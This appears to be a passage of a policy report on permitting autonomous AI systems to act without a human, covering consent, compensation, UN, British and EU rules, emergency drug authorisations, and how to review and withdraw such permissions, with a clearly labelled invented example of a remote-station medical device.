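A ship's crew might bring a station an injured sailor who is unconscious and carrying no papers. Advance consent is impossible, and an opt-out is useless to someone who has never heard of the device. Consulting the station's residents may improve the plan, but they can't speak for the sailor.

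Ethics boards have already waived consent for medical AI, partly because a doctor could check or overrule the software. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* describes a study of software that looks for blood clots in lung scans, in which a radiologist checks every result. In the trial described in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, doctors can ignore the software's warnings. The station device has nobody in that role, so this reason for waiving consent does not apply to it.

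*Artificial intelligence in trauma care* summarises a framework by Rose and Shapiro that would require full consent for autonomous systems that significantly change standard care. Under the framework, telling the patient may be enough when a clinician remains in charge. Applying the full consent requirement rigidly during an outage would deny the device to patients who have no doctor and cannot speak.

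The sailor hasn't agreed to let a machine make a potentially fatal decision or to go untreated, but staff have to do one or the other. The fairest default is probably what most people in that position would choose, provided someone has asked a good sample of them. The surveys of emergency trials don't show what they would choose, because they mostly concerned treatments given by medical staff. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a 2026 review, found few studies of what people think about AI in emergency care. The operator should therefore ask about the machine specifically, and include visitors and ships' crews in the survey.

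### Bystanders

A pedestrian near a driverless car hasn't agreed to anything and may not benefit from the trip. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) compares road tests of such cars with emergency research. Riders can consent before they get in, but a company can't ask everyone the car might encounter.

Researchers sometimes have good reason not to ask passers-by for consent. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a team sent robotic trash barrels into public places and sought consent afterwards from people it had recorded actively interacting with the barrels. It did not ask people who only walked past, because it considered their involvement trivial. That may be justified for a slow barrel, but it is harder to justify for a car, which can kill a passer-by.

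In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Hepner (2023) want companies to alert people that they are part of an experiment, keep existing safeguards in place and report harm more fully. A sign on a test car would help a pedestrian who wanted to keep away from it, but it would not amount to consent, since people can't reasonably avoid every street the cars use.

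The remaining option is a public decision. *Mutual Benefit* argues that approval by public authorities serves much of the purpose of community consultation, but only if the public is properly informed, so companies should share their data. In September 2026, for example, the Minneapolis council considered requiring a paid safety monitor in each driverless car (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Residents spoke at a public hearing (MPR News, *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations*, 2026). The council passed an ordinance requiring a person in the car, but the mayor vetoed it, and in October the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

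Cities don't always have the power to decide whether driverless taxis can operate on their streets. In California, state agencies license them. San Diego's council could only pass a resolution asking for local control (*City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026). So the people who share a street with the cars may have little influence over the agencies that license them.

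Even a local vote lets a majority impose risks on people who voted no, and on children and visitors who could not vote. Democracies already do this with ordinary traffic, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had a veto. But this precedent justifies driverless cars only if their risk is no greater than the one people already tolerate. Bystanders' lack of consent is therefore another reason to require a driverless car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, however useful it is to its passengers.

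### Compensation when nobody consented

People who knowingly accept a risk for their own benefit have some reason to bear the consequences if they are injured, but it is harder to see why someone who was never asked should bear them. Iwry's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization From 9/11 to COVID-19* treats who should bear the risks of emergency products, including legal liability, as one of the main problems with emergency authorization.

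The United States has moved much of that burden away from manufacturers. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 lets the government protect companies and health workers from nearly all lawsuits over products used against a public health emergency, unless they commit wilful misconduct. Injured people can apply instead to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, normally within a year of receiving the product. The program compensates them for lost income and for medical care that nobody else has covered, and it pays death benefits to survivors.

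Applicants have to show that the product caused the injury, which is often difficult. In July 2026, CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported on a plan to make this easier for COVID-19 products. The health department would publish a table of injuries and presume that the product had caused any listed injury that began within a stated time. It planned to propose the rule in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027, about six years after the first COVID-19 vaccinations.

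Without a liability shield, some companies would refuse to supply a product in an emergency, and patients would lose a treatment that might have saved them. But a shield gives companies less reason to be careful and may leave the injured with little compensation. For AI, the better compromise is to make the developer pay into a fund that compensates people without requiring them to prove fault. The developer then knows roughly what its errors will cost and still has a reason to reduce them.

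The fund should cover wrongly withheld doses as well as wrongly given ones. If it covered only wrongly given doses, the developer could save money by making the device treat fewer people. In the invented example, the device would act in 16 fair-weather outages a year. About 0.06 patients a year would die after receiving a drug they did not need, and about 0.13 after the device failed to treat them. If the fund paid $1 million per death, also an invented figure, it would need about $192,000 a year, or $12,000 per outage. Some of the untreated patients would have died even with treatment, but nobody could tell which, so the fund should pay all their families.

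### A consent plan for the remote stations

Suppose that 12 of the 16 patients a year are workers or registered visitors, and that nobody had a chance to ask the other four. If about one in 12 refuses, roughly 11 patients will have agreed, one will have refused and four will depend on the waiver. The following invented plan covers all of them:

1. **Consultation.** An organisation independent of the operator and the developer surveys workers, visitors and ships' crews, and holds a meeting at each station. It asks whether they would accept the device for themselves, and publishes their objections and any changes made in response. If fewer than 70% would accept it, the operator must return to the authority before starting.
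2. **Advance choice.** Everyone who arrives to work or stay receives one page stating when the device can act, how often it errs and what staff will do if the person refuses. The operator asks again each year and after any update that changes the device's decisions. The page contains no waiver of legal rights.
3. **Refusal.** A person can refuse at any time without giving a reason. Managers cannot see who has refused. Each station keeps an offline list for use in emergencies, and people who refuse can wear a bracelet, because an online register would be useless when the link is down.
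4. **During an outage.** Staff check the wrist and the list before connecting the device. If the patient can answer, they ask: "No doctor can be reached. Do you want the machine to decide whether to give you this drug?" A refusal sends staff to the card. If the patient can't answer, a relative who is present may object, and a colleague may report what the patient has said before.
5. **When the link returns.** The waiver ends, and the doctor treats the patient without regard to the developer's need for data. Continued participation in any study requires a yes from the patient or a representative. Silence doesn't count.
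6. **Telling the patient.** A doctor explains what the device did, including any suspected error, within two days of the patient being able to understand. If the patient has died or remains incapacitated, the doctor tells a representative or relative within two days of reaching them. In a small trial described in *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent*, researchers informed 47 of 50 patients or their representatives, but took 6.55 days on average and as long as 51. The station doctor will usually be back on the line much sooner.
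7. **Independent oversight.** A committee that includes a station worker and a doctor with no stake in the device sees every case. It checks separately how patients who never had a chance to refuse have fared, and can ask the authority to suspend the waiver.
8. **Compensation.** The developer pays into the fund before the device goes into use. The doctor who informs the patient or family also gives them the claim form, and the independent committee, not the developer, decides whether the device made an error.

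## Granting permission under existing rules

An authority may accept the evidence, the limits and the consent plan but still lack the legal power to let a system act alone. These powers are most developed for driving. In June 2026, the United Nations' forum on vehicle rules approved requirements that cover cars with nobody aboard who could take over. For many other AI systems, the European Union has a general law with an emergency exception. Some medical authorities have begun to grant permission in stages or to propose doing so.

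### Two UN texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving. They share most of their technical content but belong to different treaties, which is why reports about their status are inconsistent.

The first is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The regulation needs a consensus vote, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), and it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is expected to start that process and must notify the forum in writing if it decides it cannot incorporate the text. Sidley, an American law firm, predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*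 that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into law.

The second text, Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is still a draft in early December 2026 because the six-month objection period, which began with the United Nations notice of 30 July, has not ended. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* states that the new rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the June vote, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

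Nobody can yet obtain an approval under Regulation 185. European authorities can, however, already approve fully automated vehicles under the EU's own 2022 regulation, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March. Officials are still writing the guidance on how to apply the UN texts, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. Authorities could therefore be granting approvals under Regulation 185 for about two months without agreed guidance.

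### How the UN rules treat the missing driver

The UN rules divide automated driving features into two kinds, roughly along the line between levels 3 and 4. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, calls them ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user and must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If the person is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. An ADSF-2 feature must work without a fallback user from the start.

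The readiness check addresses a weakness of level 3, where a sleeping user still formally counts as the fallback. Its value depends on what the manufacturer measures, since a camera that looks for open eyes could pass a driver who woke from deep sleep ten seconds ago. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE also wants the guidance to make clear that the car should aim to stop in a safe place that traffic rules allow, whether or not it has a fallback user.

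Both kinds must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but nobody has settled how to measure that. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told NHTSA that the standard "cannot currently be quantified". Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, told the agency that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance wants performance measures for particular driving scenarios and less regulation of carmakers' internal processes, while Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check each manufacturer's claims.

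The draft guidance would leave this question open. Under an amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine and apply the standard, but no approach would be presumed better than another. The choice can determine whether a car passes. At 50 km/h, a model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds travels about 10 metres before braking, and one who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels about 21. A manufacturer that chose the slower driver could describe hitting a child 15 metres away as unavoidable.

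### Approving the manufacturer as well as the car

An authority has no pass mark to apply, so it has to judge how the manufacturer works. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests.

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from development until the cars leave service. Internal and external auditors examine it periodically. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that regulating procedures sets no minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the people involved and their judgement. The objection is fair, but an auditor could catch a management failure like Waymo's in the San Francisco blackout by asking how many remote staff would be on duty if every car requested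 help at once.

Auditors are less certain to ask about failures that affect a whole fleet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 adding an emergency recovery plan for such failures. An authority approving cars before then could demand one as part of the safety case.

The safety case must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Its evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the testing-software company Foretellix, explains that manufacturers must cover three types of situation: normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a dead sensor. They must also justify their choice of scenarios, including those where the car must start its own fallback response. This last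 requirement is the most useful for a car without a driver.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly investigates afterwards. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could then go unreviewed by anyone outside the company. In the EU, an authority must approve the vehicle before sale and so has to read the safety case, but many authorities may lack the expertise to read it well.

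Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers must notify authorities quickly of critical events, send short-term reports on significant ones and report periodically on trends. An onboard recorder stores the data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that one trigger, an injury needing "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports wants more detail, including the miles driven and whether remote staff were helping. For cars without a driver, the information about remote staff matters more than the mileage, because a regulator cannot tell from a crash count how much a fleet depends on remote help.

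In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not "definitive validation" of the technology. An approval under them would show that a manufacturer had a credible argument and a competent organisation, but not that anyone had measured the car against a fixed standard of safety.

### The British law on vehicles with no user in charge

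Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also regulates whoever runs the car. It distinguishes features that need a "user-in-charge" from those that do not. A user-in-charge sits in the vehicle and is not responsible for the driving while the feature is on, but must take over when the car issues a "transition demand". On a journey without a user-in-charge, nobody aboard has that duty, and a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

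Under the Act, a vehicle drives itself only if no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot pass the test by having someone watch each car from an office, ready to brake. It can still employ remote staff who answer questions, as Waymo does, and the licensing authority could ask whether there are enough of them.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose joint report led to the Act, considered three safety standards for automated cars: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. In a Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American respondents wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted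 looser ones.

Parliament chose careful and competent drivers as the benchmark, but it also required ministers to write safety principles intended to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. This aim covers harms that a comparison of driving skill leaves out, such as delays to ambulances.

The Act also creates permits for automated passenger services. Ministers must consult the emergency services likely to be affected before granting one, and a service that resembles a taxi also needs the local licensing authority's consent. A British city would therefore have more say than San Diego, whose council could only ask for a say.

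Much of this depends on secondary legislation. In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (July 2026), Gardner explained that the government still had to write rules on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use. He expects the UN texts to supply much of the technical standard and the Act to determine who is responsible for the vehicle.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

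The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws and excludes military systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that sorts emergency calls.

Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

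- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The article does not generally require a person to confirm each decision, although on a strict reading it would exclude any system without a human fallback, because nobody can oversee such a system effectively. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For all other uses, oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

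Staff at the invented stations can refuse to connect the device, follow the printed card or press stop, but they can't judge whether its medical decision is right. The device therefore satisfies the last two items much better than the first three. An authority could accept that as proportionate when the alternative is no doctor, but it would be reading the word "effectively" loosely, and it should explain its reasons in the permit.

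The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as sorting emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

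### The emergency exception and what it lacks

A high-risk system must normally go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. Article 46 allows a national authority to permit a specific system sooner for exceptional reasons of public security or of protecting life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission covers only that country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment is completed.

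Suppose a flood brings ten times the usual number of emergency calls, and a city wants software to decide which callers get an ambulance first. Article 46 lets a civil protection or law-enforcement authority start using the software without permission if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, as long as the authority requests permission during or after the use without undue delay. If permission is refused, the authority must immediately stop using the software and discard all its results and outputs.

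When an authority grants permission, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. They have 15 days to object, and if the Commission finds the permission unjustified, it can have it withdrawn.

The American emergency use authorization is the closest comparison, although it covers medical products rather than AI.

| | Article 46 | US emergency use authorization |
|---|---|---|
| What it relaxes | The timing of the assessment | The standard of evidence |
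| Other options | No test | No adequate, approved and available alternative |
| Benefits and risks | No separate weighing | Benefits must outweigh risks |
| People affected | No special notice | Told that they may refuse, where practicable |
| End | "Limited period", with no maximum | When the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it |

The most serious gap in Article 46 is that it does not require an authority to ask whether alternatives, such as more staff or help from a neighbouring city, would be enough. An authority could still ask, but a city that had dismissed half its dispatchers could apply on the same terms as one whose dispatchers were trapped by a flood.

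In another way, Article 46 is stricter than the American rule. The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14's requirement for human oversight. Article 46 therefore lets a developer postpone the formal proof that people can oversee the system, but a system that fails Article 14 because no human is available would still not qualify.

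The rule on refusals would also work badly for a system that acts physically, because nobody can discard an ambulance journey or a dose of a drug the way police can delete a list of suspects. If "results and outputs" included the system's records, deleting them would destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A regulator would do better to bar operational use of the records and keep a sealed copy for investigators.

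In any case, the station device could not use Article 46, because under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in medical devices has to rely on the exceptions in medical device law. Article 59 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a national authority permit a specific device before its conformity assessment if its use is in the interest of public health or of patients' safety or health. That wording fits a device for patients who would otherwise have no doctor, but like Article 46, it does not explicitly require the authority to check for alternatives.

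### Learner's licences for medical AI

A regulator can also let a system do a little at first and more as evidence accumulates. In September 2026 a UK commission proposed provisional permission for medical AI. *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (Yesil, 2026) compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Developers would have to prove a system's safety in real clinics under strict limits, and monitoring would continue while it was in use. One reason is that a tool may work well in a large teaching hospital but fail in a rural clinic.

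Yesil, a doctor who works on medical AI, worries that the plan would shift work from developers to hospitals. Busy staff with outdated computers would have to notice small declines in performance, and useful tools could remain provisional because nobody had time to assess them. The objection is stronger for remote stations, which have no clinical staff. The developer should pay for independent monitoring at those stations.

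Utah already has a similar scheme. In January 2026 it began letting software from Doctronic renew certain prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can issue them alone. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. That may be enough for repeat prescriptions of familiar drugs, where a patient can usually reach a doctor if something seems wrong.

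American law also offers a way to handle updates. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The developer lists the changes it expects to make and describes how it will test each one. Once the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. This allows some updates without allowing all of them, but it works only for changes the developer can foresee.

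While the link works, a doctor could supervise the station device as an instructor supervises a learner driver, by confirming or rejecting the decisions it proposes. During an outage no doctor can check its decisions, so the first case it handles unsupervised is also its first real one. The authority can limit only the number of such cases.

It might allow the device at a quarter of the stations in the first year, so that the device would act in about four fair-weather outages instead of 16. If the device worked as expected, this restriction would lead to about 0.19 more deaths, because staff at the other stations would still be using the less accurate card. If the device were wrong in every case, the restriction would prevent about one death. On those figures alone, the restriction would be expected to save lives only if the chance of the device being wrong in every case were above about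 15%. A shorter first stage would lead to fewer extra deaths if the device worked, and it could still reveal problems with staff and equipment that shadow mode cannot.

### Must a human always be in control?

Some people would object to all these permissions, however good the evidence. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), warns that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

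A month earlier, on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV had told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. According to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he also said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

If control means that a person makes or confirms every decision, automatic emergency braking is unacceptable, and so is the station device, because it decides who gets a drug that can save or kill. There are still good reasons to want a person there. Someone at the scene may notice a fact that the designers never considered, and can be asked afterwards to explain the choice. When a machine errs, its maker, operator and the regulator can each blame the others. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend against commercial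 pressure than one with a few reasonable exceptions.

If the device were banned, staff would still have no doctor and would use the printed card instead, and about one more patient would die every four years. Some communities might accept that to leave the decision with a person, but an untrained worker following a card exercises little judgement. The doctors who wrote the card made most of the decision months earlier, for patients they would never meet, so anyone who accepts the card already accepts a good deal of control exercised in advance.

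The card's one real advantage is that anyone can read it and see why a patient was or was not treated, which few people could do with a trained model. The authority can partly make up for this with tests, a lock that engineers can check completely, and a record of every decision, but it is still relying on measured performance rather than on reasons a person can follow.

Control exercised beforehand can also be worthless. A soldier who lays a landmine chooses the place and the day, but the mine cannot distinguish an enemy the soldier meant to kill from a child the soldier would have wanted to spare. A reasonable test of advance control is therefore whether the people who set the limits would endorse what the system does in the cases it actually meets.

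The station device passes this test imperfectly. On the invented figures, a doctor would disagree with it in about one case in ten in fair weather, and sometimes the doctor would be wrong. A general-purpose agent in charge of the whole station would fail because nobody can endorse unlisted actions. A system that rewrote its own rules, the danger Burnham described, would fail for the same reason.

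For a narrow device whose software stays fixed, advance control can meet the purpose of Burnham's demand, but not its literal wording if "always" means at every moment. It can meet the Pope's concern about responsibility only if particular people remain answerable for what the device does. The permit should therefore name the official who approved the limits and the company executive who vouched for the evidence. If a patient dies, both should have to explain their decisions to the family.

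## Monitoring use, reviewing each event and withdrawing permission

The officials who approved a device can explain a patient's death to the family only if someone has recorded what the device did. The authority needs the same record for post-hoc review, the examination of an autonomous action after the event to decide whether the permission should continue, change or end. Officials can permit something and fail to learn from its use, as happened in 2020, when American officials permitted a drug early, learned almost nothing from its use, and relied largely on a British trial to find out that it did not work.

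### The hydroxychloroquine authorisation

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for people in hospital with COVID-19. A later memorandum (FDA, 2020) described the evidence the agency had at the time. Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement with chloroquine, but did not specify what the comparison group had received. A French study of 20 patients found that hydroxychloroquine reduced the amount of virus, but the researchers had not assigned treatments at random. Doctors knew the drugs' side effects from long use against malaria, which made the risk look acceptable.

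President Trump had endorsed the drug days earlier. Rick Bright then ran BARDA, the federal agency that formally requested the authorisation. In a whistleblower complaint that May, he alleged that officials had pressed for much wider access, and said he had accepted an authorisation limited to hospitals as a compromise. The health department disputed his account. The FDA's memorandum mentions a different pressure, though both accounts could be true. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, which made it hard to keep enough for trials and for patients with other diseases.

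By June the evidence looked much worse. FDA pharmacologists had recalculated how much of the drug would reach the virus in the lungs, and concluded that the authorised doses were probably too low to work and that much higher ones would be toxic. A trial in 150 patients found no difference in how quickly patients cleared the virus with or without the drug. Then RECOVERY, a large British trial, found no survival benefit. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days.

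Data from the emergency use had contributed little to that decision. Doctors were responsible for reporting what happened to each patient. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment, but officials had outcomes for only 1,763 patients, about 32% of whom had died. Many of the patients had already been severely ill, and without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had helped or harmed them. The FDA had also found 109 cases of serious heart problems, 25 of them fatal, but could not calculate a rate because it did not know how many people had taken the drugs. To learn from emergency use, an authority has to count every use as well as every harm.

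Patients who can get a drug directly have less reason to join a trial that might randomly assign them to go without it. The authorisation covered only patients who could not join a trial, which should have protected enrolment, but some trials of the drug struggled to recruit or stopped early. According to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, use outside studies "skyrocketed", and 59% of 1,376 hospital patients in one New York study received hydroxychloroquine. It is hard to know how much of this to blame on the FDA, because the authorisation was in force for only the last four days of March 2020, and *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs* cites an 80-fold rise in American prescribing for that whole month compared with a year before.

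### Two trials that produced an answer

RECOVERY enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, ten days after the researchers began drafting the protocol and nine days before the FDA's authorisation. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022) describe its design in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. Hospitals randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or with one of four treatments, with two patients on usual care alone for every one on a given treatment. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which busy staff could report on a short form and researchers could later check against routine health records.

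During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, doctors first gave four experimental treatments under MEURI, the WHO's framework for monitored emergency use. *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* explains that this access was meant to lead to a trial, PALM, which began four months after officials declared the outbreak. Each patient in the trial had an equal chance of receiving any of the four treatments.

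| Trial | Treatment | Patients | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY | Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 421 (27.0%) |
| RECOVERY | Usual care (hydroxychloroquine comparison) | 3,155 | 790 (25.0%) |
| RECOVERY | Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 482 (22.9%) |
| RECOVERY | Usual care (dexamethasone comparison) | 4,321 | 1,110 (25.7%) |
| PALM | ZMapp | 169 | 84 (49.7%) |
| PALM | Remdesivir | 175 | 93 (53.1%) |
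| PALM | mAb114 | 174 | 61 (35.1%) |
| PALM | REGN-EB3 | 155 | 52 (33.5%) |

*Current COVID-19 treatments* summarises the final hydroxychloroquine figures, which are consistent with anything from a 3% lower to a 23% higher risk of death and so rule out a benefit large enough to justify the enthusiasm for the drug. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among those receiving oxygen by other means, but did not help patients who needed no oxygen. Without a comparison group, doctors would have struggled to tell which patients to give it to.

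The planners of PALM, a trial of Ebola drugs, planned to enroll 725 patients. According to *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection*, the independent monitoring board recommended stopping after 681 had enrolled, of whom 673 received treatment, because two of the drugs were clearly better. Later patients received one of those two drugs.

Doctors had first given ZMapp on laboratory and animal evidence alone. In the PALM trial, half of the patients who received it died, compared with about 67% of all patients in the outbreak. If doctors had continued to use ZMapp without a trial, they could easily have concluded from these figures that it was saving many lives. The trial showed that the two better treatments would have saved about 15 more patients in every hundred than ZMapp.

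A randomised trial of the hypothetical station device would take about 14 years, so the authority can't simply copy PALM. It can still insist on learning the outcome for every patient, including those staff treat using the printed card. If only a quarter of the stations receive the device in the first year, the authority should pick them at random. If the operator picked its best-run stations, their staff would make the device look more effective than it is.

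### Reviewing a single action

Suppose that during a fair-weather outage the station device gives the drug to a patient who turns out not to have needed it, and she dies. On the invented figures, this would happen about once in 16 years even if the device performed exactly as it did in testing. The death alone therefore does not establish a fault, but it could be the first sign of one. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

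1. **Preserve the record.** As soon as the link returns, the device sends the reviewers its sensor readings, its estimate, the results of its link checks, the software version and the time of every action. The developer must not be able to alter this copy. Staff keep the sensor and the syringe, and each gives an account separately before they discuss the case. If the system is a language model, its own later explanation doesn't count as a record of why it acted.
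2. **Establish what the system could have known.** Engineers replay the readings to see whether the same software reaches the same decision. They separate information the device had and misused, information it could have obtained by repeating a reading, and information it had no sensor for, such as a rash that staff could see.
3. **Compare the alternatives.** Several doctors who don't know the outcome each decide what they would have done with the same readings. Someone else works through the printed card.
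4. **Correct for hindsight.** The doctors receive the case mixed with others that ended well, and record their judgements before anyone tells them what happened.
5. **Decide whether the fault could repeat.** Engineers run the same readings through the software at the other stations and search old records for similar patients. They also look for faults that appear only when many copies act at once, like the queue for remote help in the San Francisco blackout.

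The third step may show that most of the doctors would have withheld the drug, but that staff following the card would have given it. In that case the device made a mistake that a doctor would have avoided, but no doctor was available, and the patient would have received the same dose without the device. The mistake is a good reason to improve the device, and probably the card, but not to withdraw the device.

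Knowing the outcome can change even expert reviewers' judgment of a decision. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess cases in which patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

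Hiding the outcome also helps reviewers find bad decisions that happened to end well. If staff attached the sensor to the wrong person but the patient needed the drug anyway, the outcome would look like a success. The committee should therefore review every outage, including those in which the device did nothing, whether correctly or by luck.

The authority's next action depends mostly on the fifth step. A loose cable at one station calls for a new cable and perhaps an inspection of the other stations. A software fault that makes the device misread a common heart rhythm is already present at every station and could harm another patient within hours. In that case, the authority should suspend every copy, even though only one person has died.

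### Why a count of errors is not enough

A fixed numerical limit is attractive because a developer can't argue its way past it. Suppose the device decides in all 40 outages a year, as in the original example. Of the 20 patients who do not need the drug, it is expected to wrongly treat two (10%). The authority announces that it will suspend the device if it wrongly treats six such patients in a year.

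Chance alone would produce six or more errors in about 1% of years, so false alarms would be rare. But if the error rate tripled to 30%, the rule would have only about a 58% chance of detecting the change within a year. A lower limit would detect more faults but would also suspend sound devices more often.

| Suspend at (invented example) | False alarm in a given year | Chance of catching a tripled rate within a year |
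|---|---|---|
| 4 errors | 13% | 89% |
| 5 errors | 4% | 76% |
| 6 errors | 1% | 58% |

The specification allows the device to act only in fair weather. That leaves about eight patients a year who don't need the drug, and the device is expected to make an error with 8% of them. A limit of three errors would give a false alarm in about 2% of years and would detect a tripled error rate within a year only about 30% of the time.

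A count is also slow to catch a disastrous fault. If a bad update made the device wrong in every case, the count would take an average of 12 outages to reach six wrong doses, which is more than three months at 40 outages a year. By then, about one more patient would have died than if staff had used the card. A reviewer who read the first two or three cases would probably have seen that something was badly wrong.

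Reaching the limit on wrong doses is better used to trigger an investigation than to decide whether to withdraw the device. If the rate of wrong doses tripled and nothing else changed, the device would still save about 1.6 lives a year, compared with 1.4 for the card. Withdrawing it permanently would therefore lead to more deaths, while finding and repairing the fault would save about 0.4 more lives a year. It would also be necessary to count the patients whom the device wrongly left untreated, since a developer could otherwise avoid suspension by making the device act less readily.

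RECOVERY's monitoring committee had no hard stopping rule. Under its charter, the committee judged whether the evidence on deaths was strong enough to change treatment nationally and worldwide. Its members agreed not to consider stopping a treatment early for benefit unless the reduction in deaths was at least three times its standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance. Reaching that threshold did not oblige them to stop.

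The stations can also collect more data by leaving shadow mode running after the device has received permission. In a month, the device would silently assess about 80 patients who did not need the drug while a doctor treated them. It should be wrong about eight times, or about 24 times if its error rate had tripled, and that increase would be easy to notice. Shadow mode still can't reveal a fault that occurs only in an outage or only when the device acts. To find such faults, the committee has to examine the outages themselves, which is manageable at 40 a year.

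### Waymo's cars in construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists six times in April 2026 when the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

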